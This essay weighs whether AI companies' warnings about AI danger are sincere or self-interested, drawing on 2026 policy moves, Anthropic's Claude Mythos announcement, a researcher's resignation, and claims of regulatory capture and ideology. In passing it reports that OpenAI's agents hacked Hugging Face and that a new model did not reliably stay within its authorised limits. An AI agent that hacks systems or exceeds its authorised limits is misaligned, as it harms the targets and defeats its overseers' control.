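Politicians can now win votes by accepting the warnings. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Miller and colleagues quote Democrats who promised subpoenas and protection from "AI billionaires" soon after the election results. A politician who first accepted the warnings in November 2026 deserves the same suspicion as a company that denies the danger when a bill appears. Wiener and Bores wrote their bills before regulating AI was an obvious way to win votes, so the exit polls can't explain their positions.

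### Promises and positions in 2026

Companies' safety policies are another test, because a promise becomes harder to keep as the situation it covers gets closer. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

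Someone who thinks Anthropic puts its business first would have expected this. But an honest company might do the same, because pausing while its rivals carry on gives up its influence and may hardly reduce the danger. The two explanations predict different positions on binding rules. A company that can't pause because of its competitors should want a law that makes them all pause together, while one that only wants to keep selling should oppose it.

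Anthropic has behaved more like the first kind of company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other two depend on others, so supporting them has required little of the company so far.

In September 2026, two months after its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This went further than the voluntary federal measures it had praised in 2024. OpenAI also paused some of its training and shelved the planned October release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ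 reports*. Shelving the model is better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than its call for regulation.

Altman also asked Congress for regulation in 2023, and OpenAI later opposed the first major American safety bill that came close to passing. The new request will be easier to judge when Congress considers a specific bill with penalties. If OpenAI then objects to a few provisions and drops its opposition once legislators fix them, it will be acting as Anthropic did over SB 1047.

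Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models. By citing a delay over safety concerns, he conceded that there is at least some danger. The delay shows that a company can restrain itself voluntarily, but a law is mainly meant for companies that don't.

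President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. A guardrail is for something that could go wrong, so he wasn't exactly denying the danger. Two weeks later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

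| Who | Claim attacked | Stated reason | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Policy, at the state level | The country needs one national framework | Donors with large investments in AI |
| Anthropic, February | Policy, for a company acting alone | Competitors would carry on | Revenue and its place in the race |
| OpenAI, September | None, as it asked for mandatory national rules | AI needs national safety rules | Its reputation after the July hack, and relief from state laws |
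| Amodei, September | None | AI companies need to control their pace | A slowdown would bind his rivals too |
| Zuckerberg | Policy, for a general slowdown | Companies can delay their own models | Meta's AI products |
| Trump | Policy | Rules would stifle AI | Economic growth, rivalry with China and support from technology donors |

By the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies had mostly stopped publicly disputing that the danger was real, and the dispute was about who could compel them to act. Like SB 1047, the accord calls for audits and safety controls. The companies that signed it accepted much of what the bill's opponents had called unworkable two years earlier, but without enforcement by the attorney general.

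Companies may prefer this because they distrust clumsy regulators. In 2024, Anthropic feared that the state might enforce a badly written standard before anyone knew which precautions work. Legislators could address this by letting each company write its own safety plan and penalising it only for misleading the public about the plan or failing to follow it. A company that only wants flexibility should find such a law easy to accept, and if it still opposes the law, it will need to explain why it wanted the flexibility.

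## The charge that the warnings are self-interested

Once AI companies had mostly stopped denying the danger in public, critics asked what the companies gained by admitting it, since businesses don't usually tell customers that their products might kill everyone. Critics offer four main explanations, and each implies a prediction that outsiders can check.

| If the warnings... | we should find that... |
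|---|---|
| advertise the product | companies exaggerate what their systems can do and sound less worried in private |
| bring rules that shut out rivals | companies ask for rules that cost their rivals more than themselves |
| serve an ideology or its funders | people outside the movement, whom its funders don't pay, see little danger |
| express a wish for status or a religious habit of mind | people who warn give extreme estimates and keep them whatever happens |

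### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, found the term through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the idea that Meta's advertising works like a mind-control ray. A critic who warns that the advertising is this powerful repeats what Meta would like investors to believe, but calls the power bad instead of good.

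Vinsel was complaining mainly about critics. In a later text, summarized in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objects that academics who denounce the harms of technology prefer to study the latest hyped inventions over those that are hurting people now. This could be true without anyone lying. The more serious charge is that AI companies issue the warnings to make their products sound powerful. Reader B gave a laboratory's warnings no weight for this reason.

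The clearest test came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of organizations, to test it for cybersecurity. According to the announcement, which Newport quotes in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, called this "clearly incredible marketing". In Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compares it to telling people you are about to drop a bomb on them and then offering them a bomb shelter for $100 million.

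Gary Marcus gave more specific reasons for doubt in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He pointed out that the test was easier than a real attack because the testers had turned off sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of a computer. He added that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. The cybersecurity experts in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* agreed that its abilities mattered, but some didn't accept the most alarming claims.

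There is some evidence that the announcement, or at least the press reaction to it, exaggerated the immediate threat, but that doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the model to advertise it. Withholding a product loses sales, though exclusive access may attract a few large customers. OpenAI also shelved a release in September, which Altman presumably doesn't regard as marketing.

The advertising explanation works much better for a warning that a model is too good at hacking to release, which makes the product sound powerful, than for a warning that its developer doesn't know how to control it, which makes the product sound defective. The investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and one of Anthropic's harshest critics, has written that the market "already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways". Yet people at AI companies do issue the second kind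 of warning. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In posts quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If the warnings were advertisements, executives should sound calmer in private than in public. However, this is only Coxon's account, and nobody has published the conversations.

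### Rules that shut out rivals

Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the regulatory capture charge in June 2023, in an essay on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He used an old comparison with Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal liquor. In Andreessen's version, as SiliconANGLE (2023) explains, the Baptists sincerely spread a moral panic about AI and the bootleggers take advantage of it.

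Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. He says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger.

The bootlegger comparison fits a licensing system better than a ban. Bootleggers wanted prohibition because they sold the alcohol it banned. An AI company that obeyed a ban on superintelligence would have nothing to sell instead, so it would be more like a distiller, who might welcome expensive licences that put small competitors out of business but would fight prohibition. Campaigners who want a halt and companies that want licences therefore have opposed interests, even if they use the same warnings.

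Andrew Ng made a similar charge in October 2023 on behalf of open-source AI, and Sacks has made it repeatedly since. In May 2025, he called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about" but said there was no evidence for the level of concern, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). By October he was accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). In August 2026, he attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release, attributing the idea to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

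Anthropic's leaders rejected the accusation. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, co-founder Jack Clark called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rebutted it.

#### Whom the rules would bind

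The California bills are better evidence than these denials. SB 1047 would have applied to Anthropic but not to a startup training a small model. SB 53, which became law in 2025, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company trying to shut out startups would want the rules to fall mainly on them, or at least not to exempt them. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, though it should have gained as much from the bill as Anthropic.

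A rule can help the company that asks for it, even if that company must also comply. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue but 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The rule may therefore give the larger company an advantage over the smaller one. Legislators could reduce this advantage by making the duties grow with the size of the company.

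The charge is stronger where Anthropic asks for rules that bind mainly other people. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion column, points to the company's lobbying for limits on exports of advanced chips to China and accuses it of casting suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic little. Restrictions on open-weight models would protect a company that sells access to closed ones. An honest person who fears a race with China, or who thinks nobody can recall a dangerous model after release, could want the same rules. But Anthropic's interests and its stated reasons both favor these rules, so its support for them is weak evidence of whether it is sincere.

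#### Which came first

Commercial interest can't explain where the claim that advanced AI is dangerous came from. In the 1960s, the mathematician Jack Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was the lead author of a 2016 paper on accidents in AI systems, written when he worked at Google and Anthropic didn't exist.

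Despite these dates, companies may have an interest in repeating the claim now. A company can find an old and sincere worry useful, and its managers may then stop asking whether the worry is well founded. But the companies didn't invent the danger to sell licences, because the warnings came first.

#### Sacks's test

On 13 September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for slower progress, Sacks posted that their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

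Asking companies to act on their warnings is fair, but whether they slow down can't show if the warnings are sincere or self-interested. An honest company would also refuse to slow down alone if it expected its rival to race ahead. And Sacks had already given a selfish reason for slowing down when he wrote that after the Hugging Face hack it was "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability, and that the companies faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

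Sacks also told the two companies to stop pretending they needed relief from antitrust law, then advised them to "agree not to build" superintelligence. Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are a central concern of antitrust law, so a request for legal clarity isn't obviously a pretence.

A related objection is that people who believed the warnings wouldn't build the technology. Andreessen tells readers to watch what the people giving warnings do and ignore what they say. According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks told CBS that it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while thinking frontier AI would end humanity. The usual reply is that others will build it anyway, so careful people should be in the lead.

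That reply may be correct, but it is very convenient for someone who runs an AI company, because it justifies carrying on whether the danger is small or large. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" inside Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. If so, any motivated reasoning at Anthropic is most likely to be behind the belief that the company should be the one to build dangerous AI. The company's interests explain that belief much better than they explain the belief that AI is dangerous.

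### Ideology and its funders

Some critics on the left think the warnings come from a worldview. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both the race to build human-level AI and the fear of it to a group of related movements. These include transhumanism, which advocates improving humans through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres connect the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and say that talk of utopia and extinction helps AI companies avoid responsibility for present harms.

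In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) makes a similar case against existential risk studies. He describes it as a field that combines philosophy with science fiction and took money from the technology industry. He points out that Nick Bostrom's influential 2002 essay counted a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, alongside a nuclear holocaust. People who don't share Bostrom's hopes for the future have good reason to object to that definition.

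However, this ideology doesn't clearly favour the policy claim. A permanent ban on advanced AI might count as a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, so his followers have a motive to reject one. Gebru and Torres, who reject the ideology, want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead of attempting human-level AI. In practice, their advice is closer to a halt than anything most AI companies have proposed.

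People can also worry about extinction without accepting longtermism. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive means 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Longtermism matters more when the probability is tiny, because a one-in-a-million chance seems to deserve priority over malaria only if trillions of future people count. So the critique works best against those who defend AI safety spending by multiplying a tiny risk by a vast number of future people.

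People outside these movements also see danger, which suggests that the warnings don't depend on the ideology. AI researchers as a whole gave a median estimate of 10%, and few of them belong to the movements. Hinton and Bengio came to the warnings after long careers in ordinary AI research. The part of Grba's argument that concerns the danger itself is weaker. He sees no reason to believe that software pursuing a set goal would define domination as its purpose. But Bostrom claims that power is useful for many goals, so a system could seek it without having it as a purpose.

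#### Following the money

After Coxon resigned, his critics looked into who had funded him. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reported that he received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety work and has invested in Anthropic. Wilcox adds that Moskovitz helps fund a centre that places journalists covering AI in major newsrooms.

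These connections are worth knowing, especially when an organization presents itself as independent. Sacks had a reasonable point when he called METR, whose tests people on all sides cite, "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The remedy would be more evaluators with different funders. But a link to a funder doesn't show that money produced the belief, since a foundation worried about AI will naturally give scholarships to students who are already worried.

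A separate question is whether Coxon had outside help with his publicity. On 9 September, the Fox News host Bret Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and Coxon answered "Not at all". RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) describes an email, obtained by the publication Pirate Wires, in which a communications firm tried to book him an interview that same day. Two people also told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. Coxon told the *Washington Post* that he hadn't worked with any organization to promote the announcement *before* posting it, and that about ten people in a group chat had helped spread it. If the reporting is right, his answer to Baier was at least misleading.

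Sacks went further and suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Coxon says that he decided alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports. A publicist can help a sincere person as easily as an insincere one. The firm's clients also don't share an agenda on extinction, since they include both Yudkowsky and Gebru, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

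### Guilt, status and the end of the world

Andreessen writes that impugning the motives of people who warn about AI isn't enough, and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He then questions their motives anyway, because he thinks their position is too unscientific and extreme. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* criticizes him for psychoanalysing these people instead of answering them. That is a little unfair, since he also argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. But that argument is poor, because a chess program isn't alive either and still plays to win.

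He suggests that AI researchers who confess to fear are boasting. When Robert Oppenheimer expressed guilt about the atomic bomb, John von Neumann remarked that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". This may be true of some people, but it doesn't explain warnings from those who have built nothing. It also makes every reaction suspicious, because a researcher who regrets his life's work can be accused of showing off, and one who feels no regret can be accused by the other side of being in denial.

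Worry about rank has the same defect. Grba thinks that "humanity's intelligence chauvinism" makes speculation about AI seem profound. People who are proud of their intelligence might be frightened by a machine with more of it. But Turing thought this pride would lead intellectuals to deny that such a machine was possible. Pride can't explain either reaction unless we can predict which one a proud person will have.

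Andreessen also calls concern about AI risk a millenarian cult. He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserts AI throughout. His own essay would fit the definition nearly as well, since he describes AI as possibly the best thing civilization has ever created, says it may save the world, and calls developing it a moral obligation. Grba, a critic of the technology industry, sees this kind of optimism as religious and repeats an old joke about "the rapture of the geeks".

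A religious habit of mind should show in how people handle evidence. The typical researcher gives doom a one-in-ten chance, while prophets of doom are usually much more certain. In the eight-week debate, the concerned group lowered its estimate, while the skeptics hardly moved. The charge is more plausible against people who are nearly certain, such as those who say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. They may have good arguments, but they should say what would lower their confidence. If someone predicts catastrophe by 2030 and it doesn't happen, we can also see whether they admit the mistake or just change the date.

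### What people have given up

Some people who warn about AI risk have acted against their own financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. After the terms became public in May, OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's vested shares, so he kept his, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

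Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. Townhall cites evidence that he had been there for less than two months, in which case he was further from owning the shares but still forfeited them. Nobody has published what he gave up, though Anthropic later sold shares to the public at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Mills notes that researchers who had earlier resigned from other companies over safety had worked at those companies for years, and presumably kept their stock.

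Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, and these would rise in value if frightening warnings really attracted investors to the industry. They would lose value if his warning led to a halt, which some of the politicians who cited him want. He also gained fame, which some people value more than money. But someone who wanted only money and attention could have waited two months.

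Signing a statement is a smaller sacrifice, since the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 could keep their salaries and shares. They risked more if signing would annoy their employer. Signers at Anthropic probably risked little, because its CEO, Dario Amodei, gave his own essay nearly the same title in September.

#### What a sacrifice can't show

A sacrifice is evidence that someone believes what he says, because a liar would seldom make one, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. In 2011, a retired transport worker in New York sincerely but wrongly believed that Judgement Day would begin on 21 May, and he spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements to warn people.

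Suppose researchers in Coxon's position would become sincerely convinced of the danger 60% of the time if it were real and 30% if it weren't. A listener who is certain that Coxon is sincere should double the odds that the danger is real, which takes a 10% estimate to about 18%. The result would be the same if he had given up ten times as much money, because the listener is already certain of his sincerity. To raise the estimate further, the listener would need to know more about what Coxon saw and how well he judged it.

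A single resignation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because so many people could have resigned. If a thousand researchers each had a 0.5% chance of quitting with a public warning even if AI were safe, the chance of at least one such warning would be over 99%. The share of researchers who quit would be much better evidence than the most famous case. Doubters also have no equivalent way to make news, since a researcher who decides that AI is safe just keeps working.

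Kunda's account of motivated reasoning implies that sincere people can reason from a motive too, and the sacrifice may give them a new motive. Before he resigned, Coxon had a financial reason to think that AI was safe enough to work on. Now his reputation depends on the warning, and he would find it painful to learn that he had given up a fortune for nothing. His choice is therefore stronger evidence of what he believed in September 2026 than his later statements will be of whether he is weighing new evidence fairly.

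### Who joins the safety field

Most professional AI safety researchers think the danger is serious, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. This kind of self-selection can make a view dominant in a small field even when few people outside it hold that view.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new graduates, 100 think that AI could well cause a catastrophe. Half of those 100 go into AI safety research, along with 2% of the other 900. The field then has 50 people who were worried before they joined and 18 who weren't, so about 74% of its researchers were already worried, compared with 10% of all the graduates.

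This sorting can push a field's estimates too high even when everyone reasons honestly. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe but is hard to interpret, so some people estimate 1% and others 20%. Those who estimate 20% are more likely to spend their careers on the problem. The field's average will then be above 5%, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The average among people building AI will be too low for the same reason.

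People also choose employers partly for their attitude to risk. Anthropic's reputation for caution helped attract Coxon from OpenAI, though he went there to work on training models, not on safety. A company with that reputation will employ an unusually high proportion of worried people. So public support from some of his colleagues was weaker evidence than the same support would have been from staff at a company known for dismissing the danger.

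Agreement within a field can still be evidence, because people also learn things there. Lung specialists agree that smoking causes cancer, and hardly anyone thinks this is because only opponents of smoking study lungs. A researcher could ask people for their risk estimates when they enter AI safety and again several years later, to separate what they learned from what they already believed. The study would have to follow those who leave, since people who stop believing in the danger have less reason to stay. Without such a study, surveys of AI researchers in general are a better guide than surveys of either camp. In those surveys, researchers are more worried than the companies' critics usually allow and less worried than people in AI safety.

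### The accusers' interests

Andreessen writes that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". By that standard he is suspect too, because his firm invests in AI companies. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who said that he admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. People who accept the warnings make the same argument about skeptics whose salaries depend on AI, but a financial interest doesn't show that either side is wrong.

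The charges of guilt, status-seeking and cultishness also have counterparts in what the other side says about skeptics. They rest on resemblances, and nobody has yet used them to predict something that a person honestly worried about AI wouldn't do. The charge of regulatory capture is more useful because it can be specific. A law's text shows whom it binds and whom it exempts. If Anthropic backed a ban on open-weight models but not on equally capable closed ones, and couldn't explain the difference, that would be good evidence of capture. Legislators could then reject the ban without changing their minds about the danger. Andreessen himself allows that the sincere advocates of regulation, his "Baptists", may be right even when the people who stand to profit from it, his "bootleggers", are using them.
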